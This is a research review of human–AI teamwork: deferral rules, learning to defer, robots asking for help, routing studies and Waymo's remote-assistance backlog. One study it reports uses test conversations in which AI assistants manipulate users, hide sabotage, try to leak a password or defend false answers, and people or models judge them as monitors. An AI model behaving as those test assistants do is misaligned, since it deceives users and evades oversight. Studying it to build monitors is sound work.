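In the meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results. It did help in some individual experiments, such as the census judgments that Behzad and colleagues studied. The meta-analysis compared experiments that displayed confidence with others that did not, and these differed in many other ways. It also grouped informative confidence displays with poor ones. The result is therefore good evidence that adding a confidence figure is not enough by itself to improve the pair's performance,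 but much weaker evidence against a figure that separates the machine's errors from its correct answers.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the pair beat its better member by an estimated 0.12. Without feedback, it fell short by 0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

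The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The estimates were then a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them. However, only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study varied only the feedback. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason to run that experiment, but it does not show that feedback would reverse the average result.

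Newer AI has not so far changed the finding that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. By October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. The agents may have missed studies or misread some results, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples by hand. But the earlier review, which used conventional methods, also found a shortfall, so it is unlikely to be just a product of older AI or of the automated method.

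Both reviews give some support to dividing the work in advance instead of having a person judge every piece of advice. Only three experiments in the 2024 review gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task. Their average gain over the better member was 0.22, but with only four effect sizes this could easily be chance. In the 2026 review, pairs that divided the work did significantly better, relative to their stronger member, than pairs that did not, although the studies may also have differed in their tasks and participants.

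## Rules that use confidence to assign cases

A team that divides cases in advance needs a rule for assigning them. The simplest rule is a single threshold. The machine answers a case if its confidence is, for example, at least 80%, and otherwise passes the case to a person, which researchers call deferral.

Suppose a machine is right on 80 of 100 cases and a confidence threshold sends 20 of them to a person. Of those 20, eight are cases only the person gets right and five are cases only the machine gets right, so the pair gets 80 + 8 − 5 = 83 right. If the eight and the five were swapped, the pair would get 77, fewer than the machine alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accounting for real systems.

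### When a case should go to the person

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. Let m be the machine's chance of being right on that case and h the person's. Deferring changes the expected number of right answers by h − m. The person's time also has a cost, c, measured in right answers. If a case takes $2 of someone's time and a wrong answer costs $40, then c is 0.05. The machine should defer when

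h − c > m.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives essentially this rule for an already trained classifier. The classifier should defer to the person when its expected loss (its average penalty for errors) exceeds the person's by more than a set amount. If the person has time for only 20 cases a day, the best 20 to assign are those with the largest gap between h and m.

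If h is the same for every case, this rule becomes a single threshold. For example, if a person is right 90% of the time on everything and c is 0.05, the machine should defer whenever its chance of being right is below 85%. A threshold can also work if the person finds the machine's hard cases somewhat harder, as long as the person's accuracy falls more slowly than the machine's. It fails when the person's accuracy falls just as fast. In the invented map of the rescue robot's weak areas, a supervisor who took over when the robot's confidence was 60% or less made the results worse, because people drove even worse than the robot on rubble.

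One way to take h into account is to ask the person for an answer and a confidence rating, then use the answer from whichever member is more confident. This rule saves no time, because the person has to work on every case first. Peng and colleagues proved that it can also do worse than both members. To save the person's time, the system has to estimate h before the person sees the case, which requires a record of how the person did on similar cases.

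### Learning to defer

Engineers can train a system to make this estimate. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced this approach, called learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the 2017 paper showed that a system that accounts for the expert's strengths and biases can be fairer and more accurate than one that rejects cases without considering who will receive them.

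The system has a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that prediction or defer to the expert. Each training example consists of an input, the right answer and the expert's answer. The aim is to have as few final errors as possible, whether the classifier or the expert makes them. Engineers cannot train a neural network directly on a count of errors, because a tiny change to the network usually leaves the count the same, so the count doesn't show which changes would help.

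Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a substitute training objective that the network can learn from. They add "defer" to the list of possible labels. Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to the right label and, on examples the expert got right, to "defer" as well. The system defers when "defer" has the highest probability.

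This leads to the right rule when using the person's time has no downside. Suppose that for a certain kind of image the right label is "cat" 60% of the time and "fox" 40% of the time, and the expert is right 75% of the time. The training penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities are proportional to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.75. Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives 34% for "cat", 23% for "fox" and 43% for "defer". The system therefore defers, which is the right choice because the expert is right 75% of the time and answering "cat" would be right only 60% of the time. If the expert were right only half the time, "cat" would have the highest probability.

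Training both parts together can work better than adding a threshold afterwards, because training can then focus on the cases the classifier will keep. In the invented example below, a small classifier sorts 50 daytime images and 50 night-time ones, and cannot become very good at both.

| | Classifier trained alone | Classifier trained with the person | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on daytime images | 80% | 96% | 60% |
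| Accuracy on night-time images | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Right answers alone, out of 100 | 80 | 73 | 75 |
| Right answers if the person takes the night images | 85 | 93 | |

Even a perfect deferral rule added to the first classifier would give only 85, because training has already used some of the classifier's limited capacity on night images that the person should handle. The second classifier performs better with the person but worse alone, which makes it a riskier purchase for an organisation that may someday have to run it without the person.

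The advantage depends on the classifier being limited by its data or flexibility, because with enough data and a flexible enough model, the best classifier is the same whoever the expert is, as the formulas from Mou and colleagues show. Joint training is also computationally hard. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) cites a proof that finding the best combination of a linear classifier and a deferral rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every problem.

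The largest practical obstacle is probably collecting the expert's answers to many cases whose right answers are known, a record that becomes misleading if the expert changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their own system adjusts its estimate of the expert's performance according to whether the expert's recent answers were right. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it consistently did better than ordinary learning to defer. But its only evidence about the expert comes from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it has no evidence that the expert has recovered.

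### Robots that ask which bowl

A machine can also use its confidence to ask a question instead of handing over the whole task. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of options and ensures that such sets contain the right one at a chosen rate.

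A language model proposes four possible next actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Engineers set a cut-off that determines which options the system keeps. Suppose they have 99 example situations with known right actions, and they want the options kept to include the right action 85% of the time. They sort the examples by the probability the model gave to the right action, from highest to lowest, and use the 85th value as the cut-off. If that value is 0.30, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30 in a new situation. If the model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.37 to the metal one, the system keeps both, and the robot asks the user to choose. If the model gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl, only that option is left, and the robot goes ahead.

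The method works because a new situation from the same source is equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list, which would then have 100 places. The right action is in the set whenever the new situation lands in one of the first 85. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, the planner still met its target in the kitchen task, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

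The researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food on a tabletop according to a person's tastes, with a target of 75%, and the other picked up and disposed of things in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The simpler method in the table adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a set level. The researchers adjusted that level so that the method's planning success matched KnowNo's.

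| Robot | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Table | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Table | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both planning targets with fewer questions than the simpler method, but it still asked for help in most trials. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it sometimes chose the right action but failed to carry it out. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures. *LBAP* (2024), a later method, also estimates whether an action is feasible.

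The guarantee is also only an average. A robot could meet an 85% target by getting all 70 clear instructions right and only half of 30 ambiguous ones. It also depends on the person always giving the right help. That is reasonable for the bowls, since users know which bowl they meant. There, h is close to 1, and the machine's doubt alone is a good reason to ask. But a rescue supervisor choosing between two routes through rubble may know no more than the robot.

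### Choosing from a shortlist

A system can also give a person a set of options on every case and require them to choose from it, so nobody has to decide who should take the case. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) describes an earlier system in which a classifier gives a single expert a conformal set of labels. The person is more likely to choose correctly from a short list, but cannot do so if the list omits the right answer. Suppose someone choosing among 16 labels is right 80% of the time. If the shortlist contains the right label 95% of the time, and the person picks it in 92% of those cases, they will be right about 87% of the time (0.95 × 0.92). If a shorter list contained the right label only 85% of the time, the person could be right at most 85% of the time.

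Paat and Shen extend the method to several experts. For each image, their program selects which experts to rely on, using records of which objects each one tends to confuse. In simulations based on real people's labels, this selection was more accurate than choosing experts at random or following the majority. However, the simulations had to assume how those people would have chosen from a shorter list.

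In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. On each turn, the player chose one burning square of a ten-by-ten map to put out. An AI agent scored every burning square, and the player could choose only squares whose scores were close enough to the best score. These shortlists were based directly on the agent's scores and did not have the guarantee that conformal prediction provides.

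The designers could set how close a score had to be. At one extreme the player had no choice and the agent in effect played alone, and at the other the player could choose any burning square. With the best setting, which was near the agent's end of the range, people did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the agent alone. The gain over the agent is small but statistically significant. It is impressive because the agent was much better than unaided people, and in such cases pairs usually do worse than the agent alone. The designers found the best setting by watching many people play at different settings, which would be much harder to do in a hospital or a burning forest than in a game.

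### Fact-checking with one threshold

A simple confidence threshold has also worked on a realistic task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers written by Google's Gemini. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of its usable judgments that agreed with the most common one.

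The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. When the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the sentence went to the people. On the 280 sentences handed over, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so the handover gained about 30 right answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

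Jain and colleagues then tried to help the people with the difficult sentences. In a comparison of ten groups, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. This is a serious drawback for a system that defers doubtful cases, because the AI's verdict is most likely to be wrong in those cases.

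Combined accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw only the evidence. Some of the improvement from 89.3% may have come from practice, because the 91.3% is from a later round that was open to previous participants. By a third round, raters without any help had improved enough that routing with their votes reached 90.3%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference to these practised raters, and showing them the AI's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

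### A wider test of routing

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether the gains in fact-checking would carry over to other work. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, then left 300 factual ones out of the routing tests because the AI got almost all of them right. Of the remaining 1,586, they used 634 to correct the confidence figures and choose thresholds, and 952 to measure the results.

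OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Its confidence was the average percentage it stated when it gave that answer, adjusted by isotonic regression. In the study's main stage, 420 people answered without AI suggestions, and each question received at least three answers. The participants were lay people with experience evaluating AI output, and they also rated their own confidence.

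The researchers compared three rules on the full test set. The first used a single threshold on the AI's confidence. The second used the person's answer only if the AI's confidence was below one threshold and the person's was above another. The third used the person's answer only if the AI's confidence was below a threshold and lower than the person's. The second and third rules tied for the best result. The table shows the second rule, with people's answers combined by majority vote.

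| Task | Questions | People | AI | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing a web search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Questions about long passages | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Deception: manipulative tutor | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
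| Deception: hidden sabotage | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Deception: defending false answers | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three of them factual and one scientific. The 1.6-point gain on factual questions is about the same as the gain Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking. Most of the other tasks showed no gain.

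Perfect routing would have raised accuracy to at most about 78%, because the people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The two overall scores imply that the AI was right and the people wrong on about 28%, so sending questions to people at random would lose about three right answers for every one gained. The rules avoided this mostly by using the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of questions.

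The deception tasks seem better suited to a division of work. In these, the participant or the AI read a conversation with an AI assistant and judged whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. People were better at noticing social manipulation, and GPT-5-mini at noticing technical threats and sabotage buried in routine work. But the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 on these tasks, no better than guessing, so it could not be used to choose which conversations to pass on.

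How the researchers labelled the sabotage conversations may have contributed to the low AUROC. They counted a conversation as innocent if the assistant did not complete its hidden task. If an assistant tried to leak a password and failed, an AI that confidently called the conversation suspicious would have been marked wrong.

### The questions the AI was least sure about

Xu and colleagues examined 191 questions on which the AI had the lowest confidence for that kind of task, keeping 122 of them for the final test. Across the 191, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.81. This probably partly reflects differences between tasks, since the AI got most of the deception questions right and none of those from Humanity's Last Exam. Deferring to people was still not worthwhile, because they found these questions hard too. On the 122 test questions, people's majority vote was right 35.2% of the time and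 the AI 37.7%. In the study by Jain and colleagues, by contrast, people were almost 11 points better than the AI on the doubtful sentences.

New groups of participants answered the low-confidence questions with one of two kinds of help. In top-2 assistance, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In subtask delegation, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. Another 59 people then answered the smaller questions on which the AI's confidence was below 80%, and the AI combined its answers and theirs into a final answer.

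| Help given | Individual answers right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Top-2 assistance | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Subtask delegation | 26.3% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |

Top-2 assistance raised individual accuracy by ten points, mostly by leading people to accept right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. People with this help were about as accurate as the AI, but pairing them with it adds little because they were right mainly when the AI was.

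Subtask delegation helped with factual questions and long passages, which divide easily into parts. It produced no right answers on any of the three deception tasks. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI wrote smaller questions about gardening and never asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Choosing perfectly between the AI and the unassisted majority vote would have got 53.3% of the 122 questions right. The best routing rule got 41.8% right, five questions more than the AI alone. Routing was significantly better than the AI on this subset in an analysis of individual answers, but not in the analysis of majority votes.

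Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only 5.4% statistical power on the full test set, so if routing truly improved accuracy by 0.4 points, a study like this would detect the gain about one time in 19. They had planned for a gain like the one Jain and colleagues found. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from these rules with these participants, but it cannot distinguish a very small benefit from none. Experts might also have done much better than lay people, especially on the graduate-level science questions, which would have left more correct human answers for the rules to select.

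### Stronger models and other signals

Shi and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, repeated the work with two models stronger than GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. They used 3,957 questions related to AI safety and 416 human raters, and chose tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes. People's majority answers were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet's 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so perfect routing between them would have reached 78.0%.

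Routing still did not achieve this gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better member of the pair. Stated confidence separated the AI's errors from its right answers moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, both well above chance. As in the earlier study, this was not enough to identify the errors that people would correct.

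Shi and colleagues also trained a router, in the spirit of learning to defer, to predict whether a person or the model was more likely to answer each question correctly. The router used the internal activations of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, as that model read the question. It beat both the people and the model on two of the eight sets of questions, by four points on reasoning and less than one on detecting lies. On four other sets it scored the same as the people, which suggests that it sent almost every question to them. It may have learned whether people or the model did better at each kind of task, but little about individual questions. It had only 794 training questions to learn from.

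Another router used written rules based on the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, such as sending simple factual look-ups and questions involving social manipulation to people. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read each question and applied the rules. The router scored about five points higher than the AI alone on detecting lies but about seven points lower on cultural knowledge, and on average it was no better than the AI or the people. A team that wants to route work this way should therefore expect to write its own rules, based on how its people and its machine have performed on the kinds of cases they will share.

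## Whether the person or the machine should hand over the work

In the routing systems described so far, a program decides which cases go to people. A team can also leave that decision to the person, who delegates some cases to the machine, or let either of them start a handover. A person who delegates has to look at every case first and recognise the ones they would get wrong. A machine that delegates saves the person that effort, but it has to be less confident when it is wrong, and the person gives up some control. When either can start a handover, one can catch a failure the other has missed, but only if the person keeps watching.

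### Delegation in both directions

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared delegation by people with delegation by an AI. They recruited 449 people online to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels each time. An image classifier labelled the same photographs. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct label, whether they or the AI had supplied it.

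One group labelled every photograph alone. A second group could press a button to leave a photograph to the AI, knowing its overall accuracy but not seeing its answers. To test delegation by the AI, the researchers had a third group label every photograph. Afterwards, they used the AI's label if its confidence was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the person's label otherwise.

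| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Person delegates to AI | 74.0% |
| AI delegates to person | 87.0% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did slightly better than people who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. They would have scored 77% if they had delegated every time. The AI gained ten of a possible 12.9 points by delegating, and only three of the 146 people in the third group made the AI's result worse.

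The table implies that people were right on about 56% of the photographs the AI got wrong. In Xu and colleagues' routing tests, the equivalent figure was about 29%, which helps explain why similar rules gained so little there.

Fügener and colleagues report that the exact cut-off hardly mattered, since any value from 65% to 81% gave an accuracy above 84%. When they repeated the test with blurrier photographs, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%. People alone were right only 48% of the time, but the AI still gained nine points by delegating to them with a cut-off of 50%.

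However, people in the third group saw easy and hard photographs mixed together, and did not know that a rule would later use only some of their labels. The 87% therefore does not reflect any change in how people work when they know that a machine is sending them its doubtful cases.

### Why people delegate badly

People rarely delegated photographs that nearly everyone could label. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people labelled correctly, they delegated roughly 18% at every level of difficulty.

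In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Some chose freely when to delegate. A second group were advised to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4, and for a third group the computer delegated those photographs automatically.

| Condition | Photographs delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advice to delegate unless certain | 34.2% | 76.7% |
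| Automatic delegation unless certain | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People followed the advice, but even automatic delegation did no better than the AI alone, within the margin of error. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but lacked metaknowledge, or knowledge of what they knew. On the harder photographs, people's average certainty was almost unrelated to how often they were right.

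Their certainty was not useless overall. When people in the free-choice group kept a photograph, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest certainty, then 52%, 68% and 87% at the higher levels. This suggests another reason why delegation gained so little, which is that people and the AI may have found the same photographs hard. If people under automatic delegation were also right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of those it received. The rule may then have made people give up some photographs at level 3 that they would have done better to keep. (The AI's true figure could be higher, because some people seem to have overstated their certainty to avoid automatic delegation.)

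Feedback did not help in a third experiment, with 289 people. Some participants saw the right answer and the AI's answer after each photograph. They scored 54.4%, compared with 53.4% for people without feedback, and both groups delegated about 12% of the photographs. At least half the people in each group delegated no more than two photographs in 100, even though the AI was far more accurate than they were. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people were willing to use the AI, although some participants may have been careless. Fügener and colleagues note that online workers generally performed worse during the pandemic.

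### Training people to know their limits

Some later attempts to improve people's self-knowledge have worked better. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to make people's confidence in their own answers more accurate in *Are You Really Sure?*: having them think of the opposite answer, having them treat each decision as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. Thinking of the opposite answer and getting feedback both worked, but people found thinking of the opposite answer more demanding and liked it less.

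In a final experiment with an AI adviser, people whose confidence had become better calibrated rejected good advice less often and made better decisions, but they still accepted bad advice as often as before. They saw the AI's suggestion before deciding, so the experiment does not show that they would have known which cases to hand over without seeing it.

Overconfidence could explain why the main benefit was that people dismissed good advice less often. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely too little on AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. Each effect remained after the researchers controlled for the other. Someone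 who judges the machine accurately may therefore still delegate too little because they overestimate themselves.

Explanations from an AI can correct that inflated view. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people delegate more often and more effectively, but only when the explanations showed that the AI reasoned differently from the person. People then became less confident in their own answers, but this could also happen to those who were doing well. The participants were experts in their field, so professional knowledge does not remove the need for this kind of help.

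### What to tell the person about a case

When a machine hands a case to a person, its designers have to decide whether to show its guess as well. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which showed no animals. Their AI judged whether each photograph contained an animal and handed about 1% of them to people. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it handed over.

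Each of 198 people judged 80 photographs that the AI had deferred. With each photograph, they saw a notice of the deferral, the AI's guess, both or neither. The right-hand column below is calculated from the published averages.

| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.6% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice alone gave the best result. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but did not test this explanation.

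Showing the guess did harm because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes. Without seeing the guess, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI had right and 50.5% of those it had wrong. A right guess therefore often matched what people already thought, so it was less likely to correct a mistake than a wrong guess was to cause one. When there was no notice, a right guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

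The researchers picked photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the guess would help once the AI was right on more than 63% of the cases it handed over. At its actual rate of 57.7%, showing the guess would still have done slight harm.

Showing people an AI's answers can help when the AI performs much better than they do. It helped when Xu and colleagues showed participants the AI's two most likely answers. When the AI's guess is poor, it is safer to show supporting evidence without a verdict, as it was for the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study.

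Telling people only that the machine has abstained can still mislead them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding doubtful predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate AI advice did to clinicians' treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, missing problems that were present. They may have taken the lack of a warning as mild reassurance. Designers should therefore test the notice on the people who will receive it, and count missed problems separately from false alarms.

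### When either may act

Suppose a robot flags 60% of its failures in time, and its supervisor independently notices 40% of them. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, so they catch 76%. If the supervisor only notices failures that the robot also flags, together they catch only 60%. False alarms add up too, because either one can interrupt work that was going well.

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, compared this arrangement with one in which only the operator could switch control between person and robot. Twenty people guided a simulated rescue robot through an arena about 24 metres square. At one point, noise disturbed the robot's distance sensor for 30 seconds, and at another, the operator had to spend 30 seconds comparing pictures of rotated objects. For half of the operators, the robot could also switch control when its progress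 fell short of what an expert would achieve.

Navigation was equally good under the two arrangements. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The robot's controller had also learned from earlier operators' choices when to switch, which may have limited what it could add to an attentive person's judgment.

Software agents now provide much larger records of both kinds of handover. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns (stretches of work that end when the agent stops), and experienced users in about 9%. Yet experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking steps in advance to watching the work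 and stepping in, though they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to get passwords or access (12%) and to get approval (11%).

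Most of these requests concern what the user wants, knows or is willing to allow. They are more like the kitchen robot asking which bowl to use than an agent admitting that it cannot do the job. The user very likely has the answer, so asking makes sense even when the agent is the better programmer.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The agent may have needed to ask in some of these cases, but Anthropic did not measure how often the agent failed to ask when it should have, or how many of its questions were necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments. Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, and the data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before the current models.

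### Many requests at once

A system that handles ordinary requests easily can fail when one event makes many machines uncertain at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

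Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, with little effect on the cars. From about 5 pm, the cars sent far more requests than usual, and answers came more slowly. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts give 1,593 as the number of cars, but many cars must have stopped more than once. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all the stops involved dark traffic lights, and these figures do not show how many cars could safely have driven on without an answer.

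The delays affected people outside the cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. The county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026) says at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes.

Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for its fleet of 3,000 cars. That could be ample on most days and far too few during a power cut, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each car has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, and each assistant can answer one request a minute. If the requests are independent, about 30 arrive per minute, and more than 70 would almost never arrive together. If a power cut raises the chance to 25% for 800 of the cars, those cars send about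 200 requests in the first minute and the rest of the fleet sends about 22, so about 152 are still waiting when the minute ends.

The cars tend to become uncertain together because their low confidence has a common cause. This risk is hard to see in average figures, since one bad evening barely changes the number of requests in a year. Perfectly calibrating each car's confidence would not necessarily solve the problem, because calibration concerns how often a car is right, not how many cars are uncertain at once. The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the disruption an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent failure of the cars' software.

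When many cars send requests for the same reason, one human judgment can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. Waymo can now mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives every car there the same information and reduces the need for requests. The company has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that have gone dark.

A deferral rule could also take the queue into account, because a person's time is more valuable when answering one request delays the others. When the queue is long, a car at a quiet junction with good visibility might go ahead with slightly less confidence than usual, while a car facing a possible pedestrian would still wait. The designers would have to decide in advance which risks a car may never take to shorten the queue.

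### Objections to relying on requests for help

A person who has been busy with something else may not be able to take over in time. A confidence display helped drivers in the snow simulator take over faster, but someone who joins a drive remotely also sees a delayed picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

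Waymo has the assistant give advice while the car keeps control. The car asks a specific question and can reject the reply. The assistant doesn't have to steer at short notice, but the advice can still be wrong. According to Senator Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

The machine also needs a safe way to wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that how engineers classify a self-driving system should depend on whether it keeps moving safely or reaches a "minimal risk condition" while it waits for help. A car that stops in the middle of a junction may protect its passengers but block an ambulance. If a machine cannot wait safely, it has to request help earlier, while the person still has time to understand the situation.

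Machine-led delegation also leaves people with the hard cases. Fügener and colleagues hope this will make work more interesting, since the machine takes the routine cases, but their participants saw the full mixture. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of the Serengeti photographs used to tune the system, but participants were right on only about 60% of those the system deferred to them. A manager who judged people by their accuracy before delegation would therefore expect far too much of them.

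Deferral can change how common each answer is, too. About 70% of the original photographs were empty, compared with 54% of the deferred ones. Someone who still expected 70% to be empty would miss animals. The remedy is to measure people's performance on deferred cases, tell them how common each answer is there, and use the measurements to choose the machine's cut-off.

People may also lose the skill they need for the hard cases if the machine does everything else. Chiou and colleagues found that operators were still improving after five runs and about 75 minutes, even though all had first passed a training course. They also note that after the Fukushima nuclear accident, robot operators had to learn to open doors and cross rubble during the emergency itself. Both examples suggest that a short briefing is not enough, though neither measures how quickly a skilled operator gets worse without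 practice.

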